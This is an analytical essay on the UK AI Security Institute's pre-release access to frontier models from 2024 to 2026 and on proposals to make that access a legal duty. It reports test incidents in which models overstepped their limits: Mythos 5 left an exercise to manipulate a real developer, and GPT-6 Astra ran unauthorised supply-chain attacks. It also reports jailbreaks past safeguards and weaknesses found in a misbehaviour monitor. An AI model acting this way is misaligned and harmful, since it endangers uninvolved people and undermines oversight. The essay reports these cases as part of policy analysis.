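The memoranda also gave the government more to lose. Ministers hoped all three companies would help with public services and that OpenAI would also provide infrastructure, while AISI relied on the same companies' goodwill for its tests. Google and the government agreed that their memorandum would neither help nor hurt Google in bids for contracts. That addresses favouritism in procurement, but a minister might still be reluctant to complain about a partner that hands over its model late.

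### Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and said the model beat its rivals on standard tests "by meaningful margins", but it published no model card. On 9 April, Fortune's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro missing model card* (2025) described this as reneging on earlier commitments, including one made at the White House in July 2023 to report on major new models.

Tulsee Doshi, Google's head of product for Gemini, had already told the technology site TechCrunch that the release was "experimental", that Google had run its safety tests, and that it would publish a model card when the model fully launched. But TIME pointed out that Google had opened the model to all of its hundreds of millions of free users days earlier.

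The first model card appeared 22 days after the release. It was six pages long by Nolan's count and eight by TIME's, with only a short section on safety. On 28 April Google added 17 pages on specific tests. Google had found "significant" improvements in areas including hacking but did not yet consider them dangerous. It mentioned outside testers but did not name them or disclose whether AISI was one of them.

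The dispute became political on 29 August, when the campaign group PauseAI UK published an open letter to Hassabis. According to news reports, 60 British parliamentarians signed it. The version on the group's website, *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), lists 63, including members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures as well as MPs and peers. Lord Browne, a former defence secretary, and Baroness Kidron, a campaigner on digital rights, signed. The signatories accused Google DeepMind of "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public".

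The letter relied on the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which Google had signed at the AI summit in Seoul, and was not about the June 2023 pledge or the Bletchley testing statement. The UK government put its *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) online on 21 May 2024, although TIME and Nolan both date the summit to February that year. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the full text, and three of its eight numbered paragraphs bear on the dispute.

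In paragraph I, companies promise to assess a model's risks before deploying it, and to consider the results of outside tests "as appropriate". Those tests might come from independent evaluators, the company's "home government" or other bodies that government considers suitable. A company's home government is that of the country where it has its headquarters, which for Google is the United States. Google could therefore satisfy this paragraph without giving AISI anything.

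Paragraph VII commits companies to public transparency, except for sensitive commercial information and details that would increase risk. The letter said Google had broken paragraph VIII. That paragraph commits companies to explain "how, if at all," outsiders such as governments take part in assessing their models, so a company that involves no government can comply by disclosing that.

I think the parliamentarians were largely right about paragraph VIII. Five months after the release, Google had still not told the public whether AISI was involved, and it had failed to answer a journalist who asked. Google's one decent defence is that the paragraph sets no deadline, so a late explanation is not plainly a breach, but the commitment was hardly meant to produce an explanation only after 60 politicians had complained. Commercial secrecy is a poor excuse, since the model was already on the market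 and Google confirmed AISI's role readily enough in August.

The letter is less accurate elsewhere. It suggests that a "minimal" card appeared after a month, when the gap was about three weeks, and it omits the 17 pages that Google added on 28 April. It also presents paragraph I as a firmer promise of outside testing than the text supports. These flaws do not affect the complaint about paragraph VIII, because the added pages did not name the testers either.

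Google DeepMind denied breaking its commitments. A spokesperson said the company was "fulfilling our public commitments" and that its models went through "rigorous safety checks, including by UK AISI and other third-party testers". The spokesperson added that Gemini 2.5 was "no exception". Nolan's article carried this statement, and anyone who read only the statement would probably assume that AISI had tested the model before its release.

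Google gave TIME a more exact answer. It said it had shared Gemini 2.5 Pro with AISI and with outside testers including Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis, but that AISI had received the model only after 25 March. This is better evidence than most of what emerged in 2024, because it comes from the developer, on the record and against its own interest. A year earlier, Google had been the only company that Politico credited with giving AISI early access.

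Google, one of the companies in the original pledge, gave the British government access to this model only after the public had it. That is consistent with Sunak's words if AISI then received better access than an ordinary user, but not with the promise of access before release that most people thought they had heard in 2023. Google did not explain the delay. It may not have offered the model sooner, or AISI may have been busy with something else. One late test does not show that Google had stopped giving early access in general.

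If an "experimental" release is not a deployment, AISI could be said to have got the model in time, because a test in April or May could count as "pre-deployment" if it came before the full launch. That definition would make the term nearly useless, since hundreds of millions of people could already be using a model while officials tested it for dangers. The letter asked Google to accept that a model is deployed once the public can use it. It also asked for a fixed timetable for safety reports, and for the names of the government bodies and outside testers involved in each release, with the dates of their work.

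xAI, which had also signed the Seoul commitments, did worse than Google that year because it had published nothing on Grok 4. PauseAI UK's director, Joseph Miller, told TIME that his group had concentrated on Google because DeepMind was close by.

Ministers had already been asked what they were doing to hold companies to the Seoul commitments. Feryal Clark, then a technology minister, replied on 7 July 2025 that the government expected all signatories "to stand by their agreements", and that AISI was discussing safety frameworks with the major developers. She did not mention any consequence for companies that broke them. Hassabis signed the memorandum with the government about fifteen weeks after the letter. The memorandum does not define deployment or set a date by which AISI must receive a model.

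## 2026: access to the strongest models and the effect of US restrictions

Google and the parliamentarians had argued over when a model counts as deployed. Anthropic complicated that question in April 2026 by announcing a model, Claude Mythos Preview, that it did not release to the public. It feared the model could find and exploit security flaws in networks around the world, so it gave access only to selected organisations. The Star reported that AISI was the only government body outside the United States to receive the model for safety testing.

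In 2023, most people took "early access" to mean seeing a product before customers did. Testing a model that most customers will never get can instead show the government what attackers may be able to do once other developers catch up, though it cannot keep a dangerous model off the market.

### Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5

Six days after the announcement, AISI published *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. The main test was a cyber range, a simulated company network that the model had to take over in 32 steps. AISI estimated that this would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, and did so in three of ten attempts.

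The simulated network had no defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms, so AISI could not say whether it would succeed against a well-protected target. The scores were also still rising when the model reached AISI's computing limit, so the test probably understated its ability.

The report does not give the date AISI received the model or the terms of access. Six days would have been very quick even for AISI's lightest tier of tests, so AISI probably had the model before Anthropic announced it on 7 April. A minister told Parliament on 20 May that AISI had "engaged with all the frontier companies" before deployment, including on Mythos, but, as in 2024, "engaged" does not necessarily mean testers had the model.

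AISI also did not say whether Anthropic had switched off the model's safeguards, only that AISI had explicitly directed the model to attack and given it network access. Any safeguards still in place did not stop the attack.

In May the AI Security Institute reported on a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished the same range in six of ten attempts and completed a second range that the earlier version had failed to complete. AISI concluded that a model's abilities can jump without a new release. The Ada Lovelace Institute had raised this problem in 2024. It means that one test before launch, however early, is not enough. Anthropic's handover of the newer version was arguably more useful than its first.

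OpenAI caught up within about a month. AISI found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of the ranges. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, AISI thought cyber attack skills were increasingly a by-product of general progress in programming and autonomy, not of special training. If so, a developer could build a dangerous model without intending to, which strengthens the case for outside tests.

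OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 has a section on AISI's cyber evaluation, next to one on the US institute's. Developers normally publish system cards at release, so AISI almost certainly had access to GPT-5.5 before its release. In 2024, OpenAI left both institutes' results out of the system card for o1.

### Tests without safeguards

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026, along with Mythos 5, a restricted model built on the same underlying system. A week later, a minister told the House of Lords that AISI had tested both before launch.

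A peer then claimed that AISI had found ways round the safeguards before the launch, including some that could let users get instructions for making dangerous substances, and that Anthropic had released the model anyway. The minister did not dispute this, but replied that AISI had tested the models and that the government had advised companies on protecting themselves. The exchange does not show whether Anthropic fixed the flaws before launch. If the peer was right, this was a real case of the bad result that the companies had asked about in February 2024.

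AISI used Mythos 5 again in late July, this time without its safety filters. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, AISI made 122 attempts on two cyber ranges with seven models. It found 19 unauthorised actions by the models across ten of the attempts. Mythos 5 went outside the exercise and tried to manipulate a real software developer.

This is much deeper access than AISI seems to have had for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024. It also carries a risk that the 2023 negotiators do not appear to have discussed. They worried about stolen weights, but here the test itself endangered people who had no part in it.

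The AI Security Institute (AISI) disclosed the incident and, on 1 October, described on its blog changes to the security of its tests and the work still to do. Developers could cite the incident as a reason to withhold model versions without safeguards. But Anthropic and OpenAI had also disclosed unauthorised behaviour by their own AI agents, which would make it hard for them to argue that AISI was unusually careless.

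OpenAI gave AISI its next flagship, GPT-6 Astra, before releasing it on 3 September, according to a Financial Times story that Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели* relayed in Russian. Astra was the company's first model to reach what it calls the Critical level of cyber ability. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), such a model can, with the right tools, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

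AISI tested how Astra behaved in simulations where it could attack targets outside its task. It found that Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks, which reach a victim through software the victim relies on, more often than earlier OpenAI models did. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reported that OpenAI had switched off its cyber filters for the test. The security firm Socket said in a blog post, *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, that the finding was especially relevant to open-source maintainers, since Astra had targeted simulated versions of them.

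AISI published this on 28 September, 25 days after the release. OpenAI may have had the results earlier, but customers who adopted Astra in its first weeks did so without them. AISI was free to publish an unflattering result about a partner's flagship product, at least after its release.

### Google, Meta and xAI

Much less is public about the other developers. In January 2026 a parliamentarian asked the technology department whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given AISI the same early access to their newest models as Google DeepMind had given for Gemini 3. Kanishka Narayan declined to say. The question's premise suggests that Google had resumed early access after the dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro.

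In 2026, up to 26 October, AISI did not name any model made by Google, Meta or xAI in the headlines and summaries on its blog. It may still have tested some, since it publishes only a selection of its results.

### The suspension of Fable 5

At 5:21 p.m. Washington time on 12 June 2026, three days after Fable 5 went on sale, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order applied inside and outside the United States, and to Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to the company's statement, quoted in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Willison, 2026). People discussing the June 2023 pledge had assumed that access depended only on the British government and the developer.

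The Stack reported that the Commerce Department issued the order as an export control under national security powers. Governments usually use export controls to keep weapons or advanced computer chips out of foreign hands. US rules can also treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner on US soil as an export, which would explain why the order covered Anthropic's staff. To comply, Anthropic shut off both models for all customers, including Americans.

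Anthropic said the letter gave no details of the government's concern. Officials had given it verbal evidence of a possible jailbreak, which the company described as narrow and not universal. It called the order the result of a "misunderstanding". Anthropic had an interest in playing down the problem, but AISI had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested by the end of 2025. A narrow jailbreak would therefore have been an odd reason to single out one developer, unless the model's abilities made even a narrow one dangerous.

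Unlike AISI, the American government could act without an agreement with Anthropic, because Anthropic is an American company. Access to the models ended within hours of the government's letter.

It is not clear whether AISI itself lost access. As Anthropic described it, the order had no exception for allied governments, so read literally it would have barred most of AISI's staff, who are presumably not American. When the Lords discussed the suspension four days later, the minister said that AISI had tested both models before launch and that Britain was in touch with Washington, but did not say whether AISI's testers could still use the models. AISI was running Mythos 5 by 25 July, so any interruption lasted six weeks at most.

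Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) reported that access to Mythos 5 returned for a limited group in late June, after the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote that Anthropic's work with the government had "yielded significant progress". SC Media UK reported that Fable 5 returned on 1 July, about 18 days after the order, with a system for checking users' nationality. Mythos 5 stayed limited to approved organisations. In *Redeploying Fable 5*, Anthropic also announced that it would work more closely with the US government on testing before release.

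In late June the US government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small set of government-approved partners at first, according to a single source cited in Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). OpenAI then released the model in stages. TNW's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI models, not the labs* cites a CNBC report that by July both companies needed explicit government approval for the lists of partners allowed to use their strongest models. A White House official denied that the government approved releases and called the companies' participation "voluntary".

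British ministers had used the same word to describe AISI's tests for three years, but AISI could not threaten companies that refused in the way the US government could. A company that declined an American request in July 2026 knew that the US government had just taken a rival's best product off the market.

### Parliament and dependence on foreign technology

In a report published on 7 July, the Commons science committee warned that foreign powers could cut British scientists off from AI, space and quantum technology "at a whim", citing the restrictions on Anthropic's models as an example, according to Times Higher Education's *UK scientists at risk of losing AI access 'at a whim'* (2026). The committee wanted an overall plan for technological sovereignty, with realistic ambitions for what Britain should be able to do by itself.

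The previous government had sorted technologies into those Britain should own, those it should develop with others and those it could buy access to. The committee noted that Labour ministers had not mentioned this framework in any publication. Keir Starmer, then the outgoing prime minister, had argued that a public list of technologies in need of investment would reveal Britain's weak points to hostile states. The committee replied that secrecy was unlikely to hide much from Russia or China but left British companies uninformed. It added that ministers could, if necessary, share the list in confidence with Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee.

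The government had set out its approach in the Lords three weeks earlier. Lord Tarassenko, an adviser to Britain's national AI institute, the Alan Turing Institute, warned that America would restrict access again and proposed that Britain train its own model for "millions of pounds, not billions of dollars". The minister offered to raise his proposal with her department but preferred to build "leverage" by making others depend on Britain for essential parts of the AI industry. She put the planned spending at £1.6 billion, including £1.1 billion for hardware.

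A British model would help companies and scientists who lose access to an American one. It would do little for AISI, whose job is to examine the models that people and attackers use, and most of those would still be American. The minister's idea of leverage is more relevant to testing, because a country that supplies something essential can withhold it if refused access. But that leverage would take years to build, and nobody has shown that chips or software made in Britain could secure access to an unreleased model.

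### Mythos 5.1 and the White House request

Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 for approved partners on 1 September without giving it to AISI first. IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* and articles in other outlets relayed the news from a Financial Times report, which also said that comparable American organisations had received the model. Anthropic gave the European Union's cybersecurity agency the older Mythos 5 instead, according to TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*.

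TNW's article repeats the newspaper's claim that this was the first major model kept from AISI before launch. The claim seems inconsistent with the case of Gemini 2.5 Pro and with the reports about Claude 3. But withholding the model did depart from Anthropic's recent practice, since AISI had tested a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025 and both of the June models before launch.

AISI effectively confirmed that it did not have the model at launch. The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us* quotes a letter, published in September, in which AISI wrote that Anthropic had "made clear" at the launch that no organisation outside the United States had the model. Anthropic had therefore not singled AISI out.

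The reason is less certain. A government source told the Financial Times that some Whitehall officials suspected Anthropic had acted at the US administration's request, but the newspaper could not confirm this. Anthropic declined to comment on the decision. A week earlier, it had said it was co-ordinating with the US government to widen access at home and abroad as quickly as possible, which suggests that Washington had at least some say. But OpenAI shared Astra with AISI that same month, so there was probably no general ban on sharing with Britain when the two companies were preparing their launches.

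The suspicion became more plausible later in September, when Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until the US government had tested them. Politico cited two unnamed sources, a senior American official and another person familiar with the matter. Kelly (2026) relayed the story on 25 September in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security Institute*. Bloomberg reported much the same but wrote that the administration had "told" the companies to withhold the models, though after the events of June this difference may not have mattered much to either company.

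If the US government believed a new model could be used to attack its own networks, it had reason to examine the model before anyone abroad did. But the request also delays a second opinion, which the joint tests of 2024 had provided. A jailbreak had led to the June order, and *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, argued that outside testers would need more access as models became more sophisticated so that they could help developers find jailbreaks.

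If American developers had stopped sharing their models, AISI could still have tested models whose weights anyone can download. In July, AISI and the US institute jointly examined one of these, the Chinese model Kimi K3, and found that it trailed the leading American models in cyber ability. AISI found separately that two other recent open models performed about as well as closed ones released four to seven months earlier. AISI can therefore do useful work without anyone's permission, but its warnings would come months after closed models had reached the same level.

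Parliament struggled to find out what was happening. On 7 September the chair of the Business and Trade Committee (2026) wrote to AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, to ask for an urgent meeting. The committee had first asked in July, but its request was not confirmed until that week.

### The October reversal

On 12 October Narayan announced that AISI was evaluating the latest generation of models. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* reports that he named only Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He said the government had worked with Washington and the developers "to retain access" to the most powerful models before their release, and that some of this work took place at a gathering King Charles hosted in Scotland and at the United Nations in New York.

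NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*, a syndicated report, described this as the end of the American policy. But Narayan had used the word "retain", and ministers had never confirmed that AISI had lost access more widely. They had not said whether AISI would now get Mythos 5.1.

Asked how long the arrangement would last, Narayan said that anyone who relies on another country's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". But he was very confident that AISI could test the latest generation, "as a consequence of the conversations we've had". His answer describes a weaker position than Sunak's in 2023. Sunak needed three chief executives to keep their word, and Narayan also needed the US government to keep allowing access.

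A month later, in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) still thought that AISI's way of working, which relies on developers' goodwill, had been under threat. Citing the technology department's annual report, they also credited AISI's pre-release tests with finding dozens of vulnerabilities. This is the government's own count, but it suggests that early access had been worth defending.

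### Evaluators inside the companies

In September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI companies give outsiders a different kind of access by hosting independent evaluators, and he committed Anthropic to doing so. Sam Altman pledged the same month that OpenAI would match this, according to the news agency ANI.

An evaluator who works inside a company can examine things that a tester with hosted access never sees, such as how staff use a model before its release is planned. Two people from the non-profits METR (formerly ARC Evals) and Redwood Research had already spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for detecting misbehaviour by its own models, and found several new weaknesses.

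It is unclear whether AISI will be among the embedded evaluators. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reported on 9 September that Anthropic had promised "wide-ranging access" to an institute that had reviewed security incidents at OpenAI, a description that fits METR and not AISI. The same article reported that Anthropic had withheld Mythos 5.1 from the British.

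AISI would be qualified for the work. Its staff had tested companies' internal monitoring systems, and it published early lessons from this in July. But METR, an American non-profit, would have an advantage if the US government again barred foreign nationals from a model. Its American staff could presumably carry on, while an AISI team in the same building might have to leave.

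## Proposals to make access a legal duty, 2024 to 2026

AISI never had a legal right to the access it gained and lost between 2023 and 2026. On 6 February 2024, ministers first suggested that voluntary promises might not be enough, when the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology predicted that every country would "in time" want mandatory rules for the most capable AI systems. Sifted's *AI startups stay cool as UK signals ‘binding’ safety requirements* (2024) noted that the British government had not conceded this before.

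The department reasoned that each British regulator covers a particular sector or kind of harm, and that a general-purpose model doesn't fit neatly within any of their remits. It also worried that competition could make developers' interests diverge from the public's, and that voluntary arrangements would be much harder to run if more companies built such models.

It set three conditions for legislating, however. Ministers would have to doubt that all the relevant companies would carry out their voluntary measures effectively, find existing legal powers inadequate, and be confident that a new law would reduce the risk without unduly harming innovation and competition. Ten weeks later, Politico reported that most of the leading developers had not let AISI test an unreleased model. If that was right, the first condition was close to being met, but the government still said it would not rush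 to legislate.

The paper's examples of possible duties were transparency about training data, risk management and corporate governance. It did not propose a duty to give AISI access. On testing before release, it said only that more and more people agreed the idea was worth exploring.

### Labour's promised bill

Labour went into the 2024 election promising "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models", as quoted by TIME. Peter Kyle, technology secretary for the party's first year in office, said Labour would work to make the companies' safety commitments mandatory, according to ControlAI, a group that campaigns for AI regulation.

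Lord Vallance, the science minister, told the House of Lords on 21 November 2024 that the law would build on the voluntary commitments made at Bletchley Park and Seoul, put AISI on a statutory footing, and focus on "tomorrow" rather than on systems already in use (Parallel Parliament, *Large Language Models and Generative AI (Communications and Digital Committee Report)*, 2024). On mandatory safety testing, he said the voluntary model was "the correct one" because it had made big companies want to come to AISI.

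Even when the government was most committed to a bill, the minister describing it did not want to make AISI's tests compulsory. The government's January 2025 reply to the Commons science committee was consistent with this. In it, the government promised to consult shortly on a "highly targeted" law, and Wiggin reports that putting AISI on a statutory footing was meant to strengthen its role in "leading voluntary collaboration with AI developers".

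The consultation was slow to arrive. A witness told the Joint Committee on Human Rights of a rumour that it had slipped into the new year, and expected the bill to be too narrow to deal with models such as ChatGPT. The plan had moved beyond the manifesto, since the Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* described a bill on the public-safety risks of frontier AI that the government was then drafting.

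The table shows how ministers' wording changed.

| Date | Speaker or document | On legislation | On testing and access |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (Conservative) | Countries will want binding measures "in time" | Companies have pledged "priority access" |
| November 2024 | Lord Vallance (Labour), in Parallel Parliament | "New, binding requirements" and a statutory footing for AISI | The voluntary model is "the correct one" |
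| January 2025 | Reply to the science committee, as Wiggin reports it | A "highly targeted" law, with a consultation shortly | AISI leads "voluntary collaboration" |
| July 2025 | Feryal Clark's written answer | The government "will bring forward AI legislation" | AISI tests the most advanced models |
| October 2025 | Kanishka Narayan's written answer | Not mentioned | "Voluntary collaboration" |
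| April 2026 | Narayan's later written answer | Most AI should be regulated "at the point of use" | Findings lead to "tangible changes" before deployment |

Clark was replying to an MP who had asked directly whether the government would make testing before deployment mandatory. She promised legislation but did not say whether it would require such testing. Three months later, Narayan answered a similar question without promising any legislation.

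Leaving something out of a short written answer does not prove that the policy has changed. Better evidence came in February 2026, when Chi Onwurah, a Labour MP, asked Narayan whether the government planned to put AISI on a statutory footing, which had been government policy in January 2025. Narayan replied that AISI's access to unreleased models was "unparalleled globally" and that he had seen no reason to reform its institutional design to improve that access, according to the uncorrected transcript in the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026). He offered to keep the question under review.

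Regulating AI "at the point of use" means making rules for those who use a model, such as hospitals or employers. This works for many harms, but it gives officials no reason to examine a model before release, because nobody is using it yet. Narayan applied the principle only to "the vast majority" of AI systems, which left room for an exception for frontier models.

### Parliament asks where the bill is

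On 20 May 2026, Anneliese Dodds, a Labour MP, told the Commons that AISI's analysis of models before release had not stopped xAI's Grok from producing over 3 million sexualised images. She asked whether it was time to review the voluntary approach. Narayan replied that many of the images were already illegal and that conversations about further policy were continuing, according to Westminster Brief, a website that republishes parliamentary debates.

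Grok is an awkward example for supporters of compulsory access. There is no public record of AISI testing the model before its release, and AISI's work on misuse has concentrated on weapons and cyberattacks. Even if AISI had received Grok and found the problem, it had no power to stop the launch. Preventing the images would have required that power as well as access to the model.

Later in the same session, the Liberal Democrat spokesperson asked, "Where is the Government's AI Bill?" Narayan answered that the government had delivered 75% of its plan for AI and economic growth, and did not mention a bill. The government had, however, legislated on a narrower problem through the Crime and Policing Act 2026, which lets ministers bring unregulated chatbots under existing rules on illegal content.

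The Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a much broader law in September. ITPro's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law* reports that the committee wanted an AI bill and a single independent statutory oversight body that could set transparency requirements and impose sanctions. The committee observed that AISI had no statutory power, and that regulators could neither test AI systems before release nor block dangerous ones.

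Individual members of Parliament had also introduced bills, though such bills rarely become law without government support. Lord Holmes, a Conservative peer, introduced an AI Regulation Bill in 2023. In *Parliamentary One Pager AI Bill*, Holmes (2026) was still arguing that a voluntary, "wait and see" approach was no longer acceptable. On 8 September 2026, Alex Sobel, who chairs the human rights committee, presented a bill to ban the development of superintelligent AI. Figueiredo (2026) reported in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* that the government refused to support the bill but was "exploring" narrower measures on national security risks.

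Narayan sounded more willing to act in his October speech, saying, "We will legislate wherever necessary." *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* (Muncaster, 2026) reported planned changes to existing legislation. The main candidate was the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, already before the Lords, which ministers might use to require reports of serious AI incidents. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute responded in ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* that the announcement contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers". She added that even the reporting rules might apply only to operators of essential services that suffer an incident, and not to the AI companies. None of these measures would give AISI a right to access any model.

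The most direct parliamentary demand for compulsory access came on 18 November. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed a "lack of statutory powers for model access" among ten gaps in Britain's safeguards. The committee called for an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. The government had not published a bill on frontier AI when the committee reported, more than two years after Labour took office, and none is known to have appeared by December.

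### A statutory body and a power to demand a model

Calls for a statutory AISI were different from calls for compulsory access, though the two sometimes sounded alike. Under a statutory footing, an Act of Parliament would establish AISI and define its job. Ministers created AISI without an Act, so they could close it, merge it or change its purpose without one. An Act could also protect its independence and make it report to Parliament.

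In April 2026 the White House removed the new head of the US institute four days into his tenure, and in June the administration stopped the institute publishing its model assessments, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. A statute would make such interference harder in the UK, though ministers would probably still control the budget.

None of this would oblige a developer to hand over a model. Parliament would have to create a separate legal duty to do so, with a penalty for refusing. ControlAI wants AISI itself to become a regulator with enforcement powers. The business committee would instead give the powers to a new regulator and keep AISI as its source of technical evidence.

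The committee treats the lack of a power to access models and the lack of a power to stop their release as separate gaps, and Parliament could fill one without the other. A regulator with access alone could warn ministers about a dangerous model, but the developer could still launch it.

### What the law would have to specify

The June 2023 pledge left almost every term undefined. A law that simply required "access" would have the same problem, and lawyers would argue in court over what the word meant.

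A law requiring access would first have to identify the models it covered. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology proposed thresholds based on the compute used in training and on tests of dangerous abilities, and these thresholds could change as the technology advanced. But AISI needs access to a model to run its own tests, so it can't use the results to decide which models it is entitled to see. The first threshold would have to depend on compute or on the developer's own tests, and the developer would have to tell the regulator when a model crossed it.

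The law would also need to define release in a way that covers "experimental" launches, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro's, and restricted ones, such as those of the Mythos models. A sensible rule might require access a fixed number of weeks before anyone outside the company can use a model. Even that would miss models a company uses only internally, which is one reason the business committee wants safeguards to apply during development. Parliament would also have to decide how large an update must be to count as a new model.

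The type of access would matter as much as its date. A developer could satisfy a badly drafted duty by giving AISI access only to a chatbot with all its filters on. The law could require the fuller hosted access that AISI described in 2024, including fine-tuning, without requiring developers to hand over the weights. If it did require the weights, the government would have to show that it could keep them safe.

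Developers would want a time limit, since a regulator that could test indefinitely could block a product without having to justify the decision. AISI's estimates of how long testing takes range from a few days to several weeks. The law could set a short standard period and let the regulator extend it if it showed evidence of a serious danger.

A legal duty of access would also need rules for what happens after a bad result. The weakest rule might require the developer to reply in writing and explain what it had changed. The business committee wants a much stronger regulator that could delay or prohibit deployment and suspend a service already on sale. It also wants ministers to define which risks are unacceptable. Without such definitions, a company could reasonably appeal against any ban on the grounds that it had broken no known standard.

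The hardest term to settle would be the law's reach abroad. Most leading developers are based in the United States, and a British court cannot easily force a Californian company to hand over a model it keeps in California. Parliament could instead make access a condition of selling in Britain, and fine companies that have offices or income there. The department said in 2024 that it would assess the need for this kind of "extraterritorial reach". Such a law would work best against London-based Google DeepMind and companies that want British customers.

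A legal duty would have done little about Mythos 5.1, because Anthropic was not offering that model to anyone outside the United States when AISI went without it. A British duty could also conflict with an American order. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* says the US order on Fable 5 reportedly gave Anthropic as little as ninety minutes to comply. If a similar order barred an American company from sharing a model with foreigners and British law required it to share the model with AISI, the company would have to disobey one of the two governments, almost certainly the British one.

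### The case for a duty

In spring 2024, a developer that launched a model without a British test faced only some bad publicity, and ministers would not even name it. Under a legal duty, a developer that did the same could be fined or lose its British customers.

TIME suggested that a legal duty could also reduce AISI's need to stay friendly with the companies, which Geoffrey Irving had blamed on the voluntary system. AISI could then say publicly that a company had provided a model late, or in a form too restricted to test properly, without worrying that the company would withhold the next one.

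Even with a legal duty, testing would still depend on some goodwill from developers. Outside testers need a developer's engineers to explain how a model works and to fix the problems that stop a test from running. A resentful company could supply only what the law required and leave AISI to work out the rest. So a duty would be most useful as a minimum, with voluntary co-operation on top.

A legal duty would also treat developers more fairly. A company that delays a launch for AISI's tests may lose customers to a rival that has not submitted its own model. A duty would impose the same delay on both, at least for sales in Britain. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's worry about larger numbers of developers is another argument for a duty, because a government could not easily negotiate with thirty chief executives together, as Sunak could with three.

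In February 2026, Baroness Chakrabarti told Narayan at the Joint Committee on Human Rights that Britain had no system of prior approval for AI like the one for medicines, a comparison the Ada Lovelace Institute had also made. He answered that AI was "much more similar to, say, the internet", and that it was appropriate to start with AISI's work before release and enforcement afterwards.

His analogy suits AI as a general technology better than it suits the models AISI tests. Nobody could have examined the internet in advance, because it had no single owner or launch date, whereas a frontier model has both. But the medicines analogy supports a power to block products, which goes well beyond access, and medicines regulators have agreed standards for trials, which AI testing still lacks.

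### The case against

Supporters of the voluntary system can point to its results. By April 2024, AISI had probably tested one model before release. By autumn 2026 it had tested several leading models early, some without their safeguards. Transformer reported that OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable listed several vulnerabilities that AISI had found, but none that the US institute had found. Neither institute could compel a developer to act on its findings, but AISI had almost six times the US institute's funding and more than three times its staff. This suggests that companies co-operate partly because AISI is useful to them, and that funding good testers might improve access more than a new law would.

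The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee accepted that voluntary co-operation had made AISI's work possible, but objected that it does not guarantee access to new models, as the refusal of access to Mythos 5.1 had just shown. That case also supports the argument against a legal duty, because British law would have been weakest against this kind of refusal.

Lord Vallance's argument that companies "want to come" to AISI implies that compulsion could make them less open. A developer that voluntarily reports a fault today gets free advice on fixing it. If reporting the fault could lead to a ban, the developer's lawyers might tell staff to answer only what they are asked. Separating AISI from the regulator, as the committee proposes, would reduce this problem but not remove it, because the regulator would rely on AISI's evidence.

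Developers might also launch elsewhere first and make British customers wait. Nobody has published a good estimate of how likely that is, and a short testing period would reduce the incentive. Such a delay would harm security as well as sales. If a model goes on sale in America a month before Britain, attackers can already use it by the time AISI gets its guaranteed access, even though that access would still legally count as early.

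Nick Clegg, speaking for Meta, complained in 2024 about duplicated tests. That complaint would become more serious if many countries passed their own access laws. Britain could reduce the burden by accepting results from institutes it trusts or by testing jointly with them. But accepting American results would make Britain more dependent on the US institute, and the ban on that institute's publications shows how political decisions in Washington could limit what Britain learns.

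In 2024 the department raised a different objection, warning that rules made too soon could go out of date or address the wrong risks. That is a good reason to keep technical thresholds out of an Act and let ministers update them by regulation, but a weaker reason not to require access at all, because officials who see the models are more likely to notice when the rules are out of date.

### What developers have said about a law

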